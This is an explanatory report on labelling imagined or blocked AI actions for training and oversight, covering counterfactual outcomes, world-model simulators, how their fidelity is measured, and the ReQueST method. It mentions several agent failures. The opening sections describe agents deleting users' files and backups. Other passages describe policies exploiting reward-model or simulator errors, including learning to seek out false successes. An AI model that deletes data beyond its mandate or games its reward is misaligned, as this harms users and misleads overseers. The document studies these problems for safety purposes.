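# How overseers can label the outcomes of actions an AI only imagined

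## What a label for an outcome that never happened can mean

A label is a recorded judgement or measurement of how good or harmful an outcome is. An overseer is the person, group or automated judge whose labels train an AI system, approve its actions or stop them. Ordinarily the overseer labels an outcome after it happens, for example by recording whether a program passed its tests. But many labels concern outcomes that never happened. Some AI systems practise inside a learned simulator, some earn reward for plans that nobody carries out, and some work under a monitor that blocks risky actions before they run. The overseer still has to record a label in these cases, and what it means depends on the question the overseer was answering.

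### A folder of old backups

Suppose a user asks an AI agent (here, a language model that can use tools such as a command line) to free some space on a nearly full disk. The agent finds a large folder called "backups_old", which nobody has opened for two years, and proposes to delete it. This might all happen in a simulator during training, with no real disk or user. Or the agent might only write a plan that starts with the deletion, for an overseer to grade. Or it might issue the command on a real machine, where a monitor stops it.

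The example is realistic. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, including one in which a user asked an agent to archive files and it deleted them. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of harmless requests that set off harmful behaviour, describes a closer match, in which agents treat backups as disposable clutter when a request stresses a clean or minimal result or when space is short.

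The harm from the deletion would depend on facts that do not appear in the command. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly restoring what an agent has changed. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the person or program responsible must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A second copy of the folder on another drive meets the first condition. If only an absent administrator can reach that drive, the second condition fails. If an auditor has already asked for the records and found them gone, the third fails even if the files are later restored.

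Suppose, using invented numbers, that nine in ten folders that look like this one have another complete copy and nobody will miss them. The tenth holds the only copy of something the user will need ten weeks later.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most of the terms for describing this come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its choices. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, sets out the standard account, in which an agent and its environment interact in steps. At each step the agent receives a state, chooses an action, and then receives a numerical reward and the next state. For the disk, the state might be how full it is plus the name, size and age of each folder. The actions might be to delete, to compress, to ask the user or to do nothing. A trajectory is the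 resulting sequence of states and actions, usually with the rewards included. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, where π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. A rollout is a trajectory produced by running a policy.

The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. The discounted return from step t is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

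where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. Let each step be a week, let the freed space earn +1 at once, and let the loss of a needed file cost 20 ten weeks after that. With γ = 0.9 the loss shrinks by a factor of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the return from deleting the only copy is about −6. With γ = 0.5 the factor is about 0.001 and the return is +0.98, so the same deletion on the same disk now looks fine. Any label for a return therefore already contains a decision about how much the future matters. (A label that someone collects after one week leaves the loss out altogether, whatever γ is.)

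A world model is a learned model that predicts what happens after an action. That prediction becomes the next state, from which the policy chooses another action. Repeating this produces an imagined rollout, a trajectory that the world model generated and nobody carried out. A reward model learns from existing labels to predict the label of new behaviour. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that combines the two, in which the world model generates the rollouts, the reward model scores them, and the policy improves without using the real environment during the update.

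They distinguish the two models' errors, and the folder example shows why. A world model can wrongly predict that the disk holds a second copy. A reward model can misjudge a correctly predicted disk, giving the tidy result a high score without counting the loss of the archive. Better data about disks will not correct the second error. With enough training, a policy may also come to score well because of such errors, a failure known as model exploitation.

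### Three questions a label can answer

One thing an overseer might want to know is how good the action is on average in situations like this one. Reinforcement learning has an exact expression for it, the action value:

q_π(s, a) = E_π[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

This is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards. For the folder, it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−6) = 0.3, so deletion is slightly better than doing nothing if doing nothing is worth 0. This is the natural quantity for training because a policy can respond only to what the state contains, and this state doesn't show whether a second copy exists. An agent that checked for a second copy first would be in a different state, with a different expected return.

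A different question is what would have happened on this particular disk. The answer is either +1 or −6, never 0.3. In this report, the counterfactual outcome is what would have happened in a particular past case if another action had been taken.

These two questions differ more than they may seem to. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) sorts causal questions into three layers, associated with seeing, doing and imagining. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) calculates a separate number for each layer in a worked example. In its toy model of a match, a player close to the goal shoots only when healthy, and a shot goes in only when the player is healthy and the goalkeeper is not. Each is healthy with probability one half, and a coach on the touchline can't see whether either of them is healthy.

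- Of the close-range shots the coach watches, half go in, because only healthy players take them.
- If the coach orders a close-range shot from a player whose health is unknown, the chance of a goal is one quarter.
- If a player was close to the goal and did not shoot, then that player was unhealthy, and the chance that a shot would have gone in is zero.

All three figures are correct, and they concern the same shot from the same place. The one half and the zero are both calculated using what the player actually did as evidence about the player's health, but only the zero also involves supposing that the player had acted differently. In general, working out what would have happened takes three steps: updating beliefs about the hidden facts based on what did happen, changing the action, and predicting the result.

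The same steps apply to a blocked deletion. Suppose that ten weeks after the monitor blocks it, the user opens the folder, copies out a tax record and mentions that no other copy exists. The chance that the deletion would have done harm has now gone from one in ten to near certainty. Schulte and Poupart call a question that takes the observed outcome into account a hindsight query. They show that answering one requires a causal model of how hidden facts produce outcomes, because ordinary conditional probabilities are not enough, even for an agent learning from its own experience. A purely imagined rollout is harder to label this way, because no user keeps using the disk and no later evidence arrives. If the world model also generated the starting state, it is hard to say what "this very case" would refer to.

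An overseer can also label an action by whether they approve of it now, on the information available. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent that estimates the rating its overseer would give each action if they considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use approval as a training reward. The overseer estimates how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, and the estimate must not depend on observing what the action led to. Such a reward is called foresight approval here.

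A sensible overseer would probably refuse the deletion, even knowing that it is worth 0.3 on average. Asking the user first would secure nearly all of the benefit (0.9, minus the penalty for interrupting) and avoid the loss. The refusal would still be reasonable if the folder later turned out to be redundant. The mismatch can also go the other way. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer grading that move on the spot would have marked it down.

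So the same deletion can correctly receive +0.3, +1 and "no". A dataset that mixes such entries without recording which question each one answers will contain contradictions even if no one made a mistake. Approval is also ambiguous. It can mean the rating Hugh *would* give after long thought, which is itself hypothetical, but the recorded rating usually comes from someone who looked for a minute.

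### Why nobody observes both outcomes

Statisticians have a standard notation for the outcome missing from each case. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, starts with a unit u, which can be a person, a plot of land or, here, one disk at one moment. The unit can undergo a treatment t or a control condition c, and it has a potential response to each, Yₜ(u) and Y_c(u). The causal effect of t on that unit is the difference Yₜ(u) − Y_c(u). The unit undergoes only one of the two, so nobody can observe both responses, or the effect. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

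Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, adds a point of usage. "Potential outcome" fits the view before the choice and "counterfactual outcome" the view after it. Höfler is also careful to write that one can observe *at most* one outcome per case, and for imagined behaviour that qualification matters:

| Case | Return if the agent deletes | Return if it does not |
|---|---|---|
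| Disk A: the agent deleted the folder | +1 | ? |
| Disk B: a monitor blocked the deletion | ? | 0 |
| Disk C: the disk existed only in a world model | ? | ? |

More data of the same kind will not fill in the question marks. *Identifying culture as cause* uses the example of a headache and a pill to explain why. The unseen outcome is a problem of identification, meaning that the data do not determine the answer, and a larger sample solves only problems of estimation.

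Holland describes two ways around the difficulty. The first, which he calls the scientific solution, assumes that some things stay the same. Someone who flicks a light switch believes the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because rooms do not normally light up by themselves. That belief is much less justified if the lamp has been flickering all evening. For the folder, an engineer could clone the disk and delete the folder on the clone to see which programs break. This test would not show what the user would have needed in ten weeks, so the engineer would have to assume that too.

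Holland's statistical solution estimates the average causal effect, E(Yₜ) − E(Y_c), instead of the effect on an individual unit. An experimenter exposes some units to t and others to c, ideally choosing them at random, and uses the difference between the group averages as the estimate. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies this idea to learning agents, using the example of a doctor who can see a patient's symptoms but not the patient's full condition. The average effect for patients with the same symptoms is the mean of their individual effects, but any one patient's effect may be far from it. The 0.3 for the folder is also an average. Estimating it by experiment would require deleting folders at random, including some irreplaceable ones, which few overseers would allow.

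Holland stresses that both solutions rest on assumptions that nobody can test. Records from ordinary operation have a further problem, because they show an action's outcome only if the action was allowed. Lenders face the same problem, which is called selective labels. As Wei (2020) explains in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan.

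### Where the labels are needed, and where they come from

When training on imagined rollouts, labels mainly need to estimate the average outcome. A policy update pools many trajectories, so a label that is too high for one trajectory and too low for another may do little harm, provided the errors are not consistently in one direction. When rewarding a written plan, the label is closer to the overseer's approval of the plan, because the overseer has only the plan and some knowledge of the situation.

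When a monitor decides whether to block an agent's action, it needs an average or a verdict. Judging later whether it was right to block this particular deletion requires a counterfactual outcome.

Overseers can draw on sources that yield measurements, estimates or opinions. A measurement records something that happened. An estimate is for a quantity that has a right answer, but one nobody observed. A label that records an opinion can be accurate about what a judge thinks even if the judge is wrong about what would have happened.

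Some methods mix these. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate from the original files until the user commits them. The deletion then really runs, and the user can inspect which files would disappear, but this doesn't show who will miss them.

| Source of the label | With the backup folder | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A world model plays the deletion forward | An estimate |
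| Human judgement | A person watches or reads the imagined deletion and rates it | An opinion |
| Records of other actions | An analyst uses logs of what agents did with similar folders | An estimate, built from measurements |
| Graded plans | A judge scores the written plan, for example on whether it looks for a second copy | An opinion |
| Forecasts | A person or model predicts, before the command runs, whether the user will lose data | An estimate |
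| Partial real execution | The file system stages the deletion without committing it | A measurement of the part that ran, an estimate of the rest |

These differences are easy to lose track of once labels become training data. A reward model trained on people's ratings might output 0.83 for the deletion. That number is a prediction of how people would rate the deletion, though it looks like a measurement.

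## Simulating the outcome and testing the simulator

The most direct way to label an action that nobody carried out is to simulate it and score the result. The score is an estimate, and its value depends on how often the simulator agrees with reality. Most of the recent evidence comes from robotics. A real robot trial is slow because someone has to watch the arm and reset the objects, but at the end it is clear whether, for example, the carrot is in the bowl. The effects of deleting a folder take longer to learn.

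### The procedure

The simulators in the 2026 robot studies are mostly video world models. Such a model takes camera images and a sequence of arm movements, and generates the video that the cameras would record next. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, describe a full procedure for checking one:

1. Run several versions of a robot policy on a real robot. For each trial, record the opening image, the instruction, the video and a human verdict on whether the robot succeeded.
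2. Train the world model on other trials, and keep the test trials and their object layouts out of its training data.
3. Start the world model from the opening image of a test trial. The policy chooses an action, the model generates the next images, and the policy chooses again from those images until the task ends.
4. Score the generated video and compare the verdict with the real one.

Both versions have to start from the same scene, because otherwise a difference in success could mean that one of them had an easier layout.

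In step 3 the policy reacts to images the model generated, so errors can build on each other. A complete episode in this study chains 20 to 30 generated segments. Over 40 seconds, the video from several general-purpose models was plausible at first, but then the viewpoint drifted or objects got mixed up with one another.

Some studies use an easier test, replaying the policy's recorded actions from the real trial in the world model, so the policy never sees a generated image. This tests only whether the model predicts the consequences of given actions, but those actions can also reveal what happened in the real trial. If the robot dropped a block and went back for it, the recorded actions include the trip back. A policy that has never run has no recorded actions to supply this information.

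### The scorer's own mistakes

A person or a model has to watch the generated video and decide whether the robot did the task, and that judgment can be wrong even when the video is accurate.

Suppose a scorer mislabels 10% of successful videos as failures and 10% of failed videos as successes. A policy that succeeds in 20% of its generated videos then gets a reported success rate of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%, and one that succeeds in 80% gets 74%. The scorer therefore overstates the success rate of weak policies and understates that of strong ones, even if the simulator is perfect.

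Ma and colleagues measured this kind of error for a vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text. They trained it to grade generated videos from 0 to 3, as people had. On more than 5,000 videos, it matched the human score exactly 87.8% of the time and came within one point 99.2% of the time. Its weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts chance matches and penalises large misses more heavily, was 0.73.

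They call this near-perfect agreement, which seems generous, because a judge that is one point off may have mistaken a wrong outcome for a right one, or the reverse. On their scale, a 2 means the video shows the right outcome with visible flaws, and a 1 means it shows the wrong outcome but looks clean.

Some automatic scores closely matched human scores, while others were misleading. Across the world models that teams submitted to a public challenge, a measure of whether objects kept their appearance from frame to frame had a correlation of 0.88 with the human scores. For a vision-language model given only a prompt, the correlation was 0.84 when the prompt asked whether the video followed the instruction, but −0.11 when it asked about contact, friction and inertia. A measure of how steady the background looked had a correlation of −0.45, and a model that ignores every action and generates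 a still picture would get a perfect score on it.

Most validation studies report one figure for the simulator and the scorer together. Running the same scorer on videos of the real trials, where the outcome is already recorded, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the scorer.

### How errors in the model add up

The previous section distinguished errors in predicting what happens from errors in judging how good it is. Timor and colleagues prove a bound that gives each its own term:

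|J(π, M) − J(π, M̂)| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + [γ L_r (1 + L_π)] / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ L_f (1 + L_π))] × ε_dyn

Here J(π, M) is the discounted return of policy π in the real environment M, and M̂ is the learned copy. The reward error ε_rew is the largest mistake the reward model makes about any state and action. The dynamics error ε_dyn is the largest distance between the predicted next state and the real one. L_f, L_r and L_π are Lipschitz constants for the environment's dynamics, the reward and the policy. They limit how much each one's output can change for a given change in its input.

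If the reward model is off by at most ε_rew at every step, its discounted errors add up to at most ε_rew(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε_rew / (1 − γ), which is the reward term.

The dynamics term is larger because a wrong state leads to further wrong states. Let δₜ be the distance between the real and the imagined state at step t. The policy reacts to the imagined state, so its action is off too, by up to L_π δₜ. The environment then carries both differences forward, and the model adds a fresh error:

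δₜ₊₁ ≤ L_f (1 + L_π) δₜ + ε_dyn

Each gap shifts the reward by at most L_r (1 + L_π) δₜ. The discounted sum of these shifts gives the second term. The sum converges only if γ L_f (1 + L_π) is below 1, which the lemma assumes.

Suppose γ = 0.9, L_f = 0.4, L_r = 1, L_π = 0.5, the reward error is 0.05 and the dynamics error is 0.02. The reward term is then 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5. The gap between the states is at most 0.02 after one step, 0.032 after two and 0.039 after three, and it never exceeds 0.05. The dynamics error has a coefficient of 1.35 / (0.1 × 0.46), or about 29.3, so the dynamics term is about 0.59. The simulated return can therefore be wrong by at most 1.09, and the dynamics term makes up more than half of that bound even though the dynamics error is smaller than the reward error.

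The result is very sensitive to L_f. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.7 increases the dynamics term from 0.59 to about 4.9. At 0.75 the condition fails and the lemma gives no bound. Timor and colleagues leave this case open.

They checked the bound on 525 test configurations, 150 of them synthetic and 375 from a standard family of control problems. It held every time, but at the median it was about 65 times the actual error. In the worst configurations, the actual error was more than 99.8% of the bound, so dividing the bound by 65 would make it too low there.

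The bound is too loose to be useful for the backup folder. Suppose the state records 1 if there is a second copy and 0 if there isn't. Two disks that differ only in that digit differ by 20 in reward when the user needs the file, so L_r is at least 20. If the world model gets the digit wrong, ε_dyn is at least 1. With the other constants as above, the bound allows the simulated return to be off by 587, although the true return is either +1 or −6.

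The lemma also assumes deterministic dynamics and uses worst-case errors over all possible states, which nobody can measure. In some of their experiments, Timor and colleagues use average errors on held-out data instead. The lemma is mainly useful for showing which error matters more, for example when splitting a budget between dynamics data and labels. Measuring a particular simulator's error requires comparing its predictions with what actually happens.

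### Four measures of fidelity

Suppose an evaluator tests K policies, where policy i has a real success rate sᵢ and a simulated one ŝᵢ. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, report these measures of how well the two agree:

- **Pearson correlation** shows how close the pairs (sᵢ, ŝᵢ) come to a straight line. With μ and μ̂ as the two averages, r = Σ(sᵢ − μ)(ŝᵢ − μ̂) / √[Σ(sᵢ − μ)² × Σ(ŝᵢ − μ̂)²].
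- **Rank correlation** (Spearman's) applies the same formula to the policies' ranks, so only their order counts.
- **Mean maximum rank violation** weights ordering mistakes by their importance. If the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, the violation vᵢⱼ is the real gap |sᵢ − sⱼ|, and otherwise it is 0. The measure takes each policy's largest violation and averages them: (1/K) Σᵢ maxⱼ vᵢⱼ.
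- **Mean absolute error** is the average distance between the rates, (1/K) Σ|ŝᵢ − sᵢ|, usually in percentage points.

These can disagree badly, as an invented example with three policies and two simulators shows:

| | Real | Generous simulator | Erratic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak policy | 20% | 45% | 20% |
| Middling policy | 40% | 65% | 50% |
| Strong policy | 60% | 85% | 45% |
| Pearson correlation | | 1.00 | 0.78 |
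| Rank correlation | | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | | 0 | 0.13 |
| Mean absolute error | | 25 points | 8.3 points |

The generous simulator adds 25 percentage points to every policy's success rate. It scores perfectly on three of the measures, and an overseer who only wants to pick the best policy can rely on it. But an overseer who approves any policy with a success rate of at least 60% would approve the middling one, whose simulated rate is 65% but whose real rate is 40%. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that simulated success rates are accurate, though a few real trials could reveal a constant offset like this one. The erratic simulator has a smaller average error but picks the wrong policy as the best.

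### How well robot simulators predict success

The closest agreement with real results in these studies comes from HF-WM, the video world model that Tu and colleagues built. They tested six robot policies, each with 90 matched real sessions, for a total of 540 evaluations. HF-WM generated a video from each session's opening image and recorded actions, and GPT-5 judged the videos. The resulting success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.983 with the real ones, a rank correlation of 0.956 and a mean absolute error of 2.41 points. The mean maximum rank violation was only 0.002. It came from two policies that tied in simulation but differed by one success in 90 real sessions. That difference is 0.011, which averages to 0.002 over the six policies.

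That result is impressive, but the test was fairly easy. It replayed recorded actions and averaged over 90 sessions, so mistakes in opposite directions could cancel. It also included only six policies. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.983 from six points is compatible with a true value from about 0.84 to above 0.99.

Letting the policy act inside the model is harder. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained 18 policies on demonstrations of different quantity and quality, so that the policies varied widely in skill. They ran each policy 20 times on a real robot and 50 times in the world model, and the two sets of success rates had a correlation of 0.877. Noise in the real trials must explain some of the gap between that figure and 1. If a policy succeeds half the time, 20 trials measure its success rate with a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so even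 a perfect simulator would not match the real results exactly.

*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) reports even lower correlations. Three policies acted inside several world models on 17 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether they succeeded. Across policies and tasks, the correlation between judged and real success rates was 0.51 for a standard world model, and 0.57 and 0.62 for two versions whose internal representation had been made easier to predict. The standard errors were 0.07 to 0.10, so these differences could be due to chance.

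The models differed much more clearly when the simulation used less computation. The models turn noise into video over a number of passes. With two passes instead of ten, the standard model's correlation fell to 0.21, while the other two had 0.51 and 0.67. The policies and the judge stayed the same, so the drop must come from the videos. An overseer who validates a simulator at one setting and then runs it with less computation has not validated the simulator in use.

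An overseer who labels individual rollouts needs a simulator that is accurate on each episode, not only on average. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the episode-by-episode counts needed to check this. Four policies attempted 60 scenes each, for 240 episodes in all. World models then generated a video from each recorded action sequence, and people who didn't know which model had made each video judged whether the task succeeded. These judgments were compared with outcomes in RoboTwin, a conventional physics simulator, so the study measures agreement between simulators, not agreement with real robots.

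Across 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty, the mean absolute error was 7.08 points for the paper's model, also named DreamTrue, and 12.92 for an earlier model called Ctrl-World. With ten episodes per combination, the errors total 17 and 31 miscounted successes. More episodes than that had the wrong outcome, 23 for DreamTrue and 39 for Ctrl-World, because a false success and a missed success in the same combination cancel out in the success count.

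| Study | What drove the simulator | What it had to match | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | Recorded actions | Real success rates of 6 policies | 0.983 |
| Li and colleagues | Recorded actions | Physics-simulator success rates in 24 combinations | 0.964 |
| Yin and colleagues | The policy, reacting to generated images | Real success rates of 18 policies | 0.877 |
| Scardecchia and Yang | The policy, reacting to generated images | Real success rates of 3 policies on 17 tasks | 0.51 to 0.62 |

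The two studies that replayed recorded actions have the two highest correlations. Replay may not be the whole reason, because these studies also differ from the others in their tasks, robots and scorers. Still, someone labelling an untried policy's behaviour should probably expect a correlation closer to those in the lower rows.

Choosing between individual actions seems even harder. Tu and colleagues also ran an experiment in a standard simulated environment, where a policy proposed four candidate movements at each step. HF-WM simulated the result of each, and a separate scoring model picked the best. The success rate rose from 27.8% to 30.0%. Four proposals from the same policy may not differ much, which limits what any simulator could add, but the gain is still small for a model whose policy-level correlation was 0.983.

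### Why simulators err towards success

Of Ctrl-World's 39 wrong outcomes, 26 were false completions, in which the video showed the task done although the attempt had failed. DreamTrue cut these to 12. The two models missed similar numbers of successes, 13 for Ctrl-World and 11 for DreamTrue. Yin and colleagues also found that the most common failure in world models trained on human demonstrations was "hallucinated success", in which the gripper misses the object but the object rises anyway in the video.

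The likely cause is the training data. People record demonstrations to show a robot how to do something, so the recordings mostly show successful attempts. A model trained on few missed grasps tends to generate video in which the grasp succeeds.

A comparison by Yin and colleagues supports this. They trained one world model on six hours of human demonstrations and another on six hours of autonomous play, in which a vision-language model suggested tasks and a robot attempted them, often clumsily. On successful episodes, the two models' videos matched the real ones about equally well, with perceptual errors of 0.084 and 0.082. On missed grasps, the play-trained model's error was clearly lower, at 0.066 against 0.080. Both models had the same amount of data, so the difference came from what the data contained.

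A text description of the task can bias a simulator in the same direction. Tu and colleagues found that when a world model receives one along with the actions, its video may follow the description instead of the actions. They therefore used the same uninformative prompt for every robot clip.

For an overseer, the damage depends on how often the policy really succeeds. In the data of Li and colleagues, 40% of the attempts succeeded. When a DreamTrue video showed success, the attempt had really succeeded 88% of the time, against 76% for Ctrl-World. Now suppose that a weaker policy succeeds only 10% of the time and that the models' error rates stay the same. DreamTrue shows success in 89% of the real successes and 8% of the real failures, so in 1,000 attempts it would show about 89 true successes and 75 false ones. A "success" label would then be right only 54% of the time, and with Ctrl-World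 only 35%. The labels are least reliable early in training, when the policy is poor and most needs correction. (A policy trained on them may also learn to seek out the false successes.)

Instead of collecting real failures, DreamTrue and HF-WM both try to teach the simulator about failure by altering recorded movements, for instance so that the gripper ends up beside the object or opens too early. The world model then generates videos of each altered movement. No real video of that movement exists for comparison, so a judge scores the generated videos for physical plausibility, and training favours the plausible ones.

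Li and colleagues built their judge from human annotations of defects such as objects that vanish or float. People who didn't know which model had made which video found an implausible interaction in 48% of the videos of altered movements before this training and in 6% after it. It isn't clear how much this contributed to the better success estimates, because DreamTrue also differs from Ctrl-World in other ways.

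Plausibility is also a limited standard. When Tu and colleagues rewarded only plausibility, their model tended to generate scenes in which almost nothing moved, or sensible-looking motion that contradicted the commanded action, so they had to add a separate reward for following the action. A judge of plausibility can rule out a cup that hangs in the air, but when a gripper holds a cup by the rim, a slip and a firm hold both look plausible. Only real trials, or a model that has learned from many of them, can show how often each happens.

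### Language models as simulated computers

A language model can simulate the computer that an agent works on. It reads the agent's command and everything that came before, then writes the text that a terminal or web page would return, and the agent responds with its next command. *From Word to World* (2025) tested language models as simulators of five text environments. With enough training, they kept track of the environment's state and helped agents improve, but the benefit depended on how much of the agents' behaviour the training data covered and on how complex the environment was. Coverage also mattered in the robot results.

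Validating the simulator is in some ways easier here than with robots. An engineer can run the same commands in the simulator and on a disposable copy of a real machine, and compare the outputs thousands of times at little expense. The fidelity measures used for robots also apply, with agents in place of robot policies.

But matching the output is a weak test of whether the simulator predicted the consequences. On a typical Unix system, the command that deletes a folder prints nothing when it works, so a simulator that prints nothing matches the output perfectly, whether or not the folder held the only copy of something. A stricter test compares the simulated machine with the real one after the whole session, including which files exist, what they contain and which programs are still running, but it doesn't cover what the user will need in ten weeks.

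A simulated computer also has to invent whatever the history leaves open. Suppose the agent searches for another copy of "backups_old" before deleting it. The language model simulating the computer has no disk to search. In the invented numbers from the previous section, nine in ten such folders have a second copy, so "found" is the most likely answer. If the model always gives that answer, the agent never encounters a folder without a second copy, and deletion earns +1 every time instead of an average of 0.3. To keep the average right, the simulated search has to find nothing one time in ten, and the rest of the rollout has to stay consistent with that result.

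The robot results on text prompts suggest that a language model used as the simulator may write outputs in which the user's request succeeds if it has read that request. It is therefore probably safer to show the simulator the agent's commands but not the goal.

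## Asking people to label imagined behaviour

A world model can generate a video of a car leaving the road without a real car having to do so. If people label enough of these videos, a reward model can learn what to avoid before the agent does anything dangerous. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a method called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization", in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. Their experiments used simulated users, but later studies built on the method with human labellers.

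### How ReQueST works

ReQueST is meant for a user who can recognise good and dangerous behaviour but can't write a formula for it, and whose time is expensive. It has six steps:

1. Collect trajectories from the training environment and fit a model p(τ) of how likely any trajectory τ is. This is the probability of the starting state times the probability of each next state, given the state and action before it.
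2. Use the model to synthesise hypothetical trajectories that would be informative to label.
3. Ask the user to label each transition (a state, an action and the next state) as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Retrain an ensemble of reward models on all the labels so far. The ensemble is a set of networks that learn from the same labels but start from different random weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the user is satisfied with what the reward models treat as good and bad.
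6. Deploy an agent that plans with the two learned models. It predicts the results of possible action sequences, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out the first part and plans again.

The trajectories in step 1 should ideally be safe. Reddy and colleagues used random actions, which can be unsafe, to keep their experiments simple. They suggest safe expert demonstrations as an alternative.

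Each network gives a probability for each of the three labels. ReQueST averages these over the ensemble and converts them to a reward using a fixed value for each label. In a navigation task the values were 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe, so a transition that is 70% likely to be good and 10% likely to be unsafe has a predicted reward of 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. In a car racing game the values were 10, 0 and −1, to stop the car from being too cautious. The same probabilities then give a reward of 7 − 0.1 = 6.9. The person who sets the values therefore decides how much an unsafe outcome matters, not the user who labels it.

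### Choosing which hypotheticals to show

A random imagined trajectory is often a waste of the user's time. ReQueST instead searches for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J measures how informative the trajectory would be, log p(τ) measures how plausible it is, and λ sets the weight on plausibility. ReQueST synthesises one trajectory for each of four versions of J:

- **Highest uncertainty.** J is the disagreement between the networks in the ensemble. If one network gives a 90% chance of "unsafe" and another gives 10%, a label will show which is closer. If both give 50%, the disagreement is zero, so this version tends to pass over cases that every network finds equally ambiguous.
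- **Highest predicted reward.** These trajectories show the user what the reward model currently considers excellent. If the user disagrees, the label corrects an error that an agent could have exploited.
- **Lowest predicted reward.** These supply examples of unsafe states, which are rare in ordinary data, and let the user check that the model has the right idea of danger.
- **Highest novelty.** J rewards distance from the trajectories the user has already labelled. This helps most at the start, when the networks' uncertainty is not yet informative.

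The navigation task illustrates the second version. The starting data contained neutral states in the lower left of a square and good states inside a goal region further up and to the right. The reward model extrapolated that states even further up and to the right would be better, so the first trajectories with the highest predicted reward ended in the far corner, beyond the goal. After the simulated user labelled these as neutral, later trajectories moved into the goal region.

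If λ is too low, the search can produce trajectories that make no sense to the user or that the agent will never encounter. In the backup folder example from the first section, it might invent a folder with a negative size and a last-opened date in the future. If λ is too high, the search stays with ordinary cases. It would keep showing folders that have a second copy, and the user would never get to label the deletion of an only copy.

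The best value of λ differed between tasks. An intermediate value worked best for recognising handwritten digits, and λ = 0 was essential in the navigation task. In car racing, the best results came from λ = ∞, which forces every next state to be the one the world model predicted. Reddy and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the test situations were from the training situations. The digit and navigation tasks were designed to have a large gap between the two, so unusual queries were useful. Car racing had no such gap, and strange images of a track are hard to label.

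### Results with simulated users

In the navigation task, the reward model learned to classify every unsafe state correctly, and the deployed agent never entered one. The baselines used labels only for trajectories that an agent had actually followed in the training environment. They did not learn to identify any unsafe states, and their agents had a failure rate of 75%.

This result is less impressive than it sounds. The agent started far from a trap during training and close to it in the test, so the baselines rarely encountered the trap in training. ReQueST could query a single hypothetical jump from the start to any point in the square. The dynamics were also hard-coded, not learned. Reddy and colleagues describe the comparison between λ = 0 and λ = ∞ in this task as a sanity check. When they tested the reward models for digits and navigation in the same situations as in training, ReQueST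 did no better than the baselines, and sometimes worse.

Car racing is a better test because the world model there learned from images. ReQueST again beat the baselines. Leaving out the queries with the lowest predicted reward hurt most in this task, probably because the other queries rarely showed the car off the road.

In all three tasks, a program labelled the trajectories using the true reward function. Its labels therefore had none of the errors a person might make from boredom or from misreading a blurred image, and it always gave the same label to the same state.

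### What changed with real people

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced the program with paid contractors. Their agent moved around a three-dimensional arena in first-person view and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate, without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors, told to stay away from the edge, spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the world model, while labelling took only 10 hours.

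The labels also changed, from the original method's three categories to "reward sketches". Contractors watched 50-frame clips and used the mouse to draw a curve that rated every moment between −1 and 1. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum near the edge. With the three original labels, the agent barely managed to eat one apple consistently. Only about 10 of the first 500 imagined trajectories showed an apple being eaten, so "good" labels were very rare, whereas a sketch also gives credit for getting closer.

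The agent trained on sketches ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent, which received the true rewards, ate all three but fell off the edge more than 900 times before learning not to. ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, depending on the size of the arena. All the unsafe events during its training were slips by contractors who were exploring the arena. Removing the trajectories with slips and repeating the procedure made no significant difference to the agent's safety, so the labellers only needed to see the agent come close to falling.

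That works for a cliff but not for every danger. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where there are almost no intermediate states between safe and broken. Deleting a folder is similar, because the disk looks fine until the command runs.

The researchers had trouble judging the reward models without running the agent, because a model's error on held-out sketches poorly predicted the agent's performance. They therefore chose the reward model's settings by the agent's results in the "real" environment, and they point out that this would not be possible in a real application.

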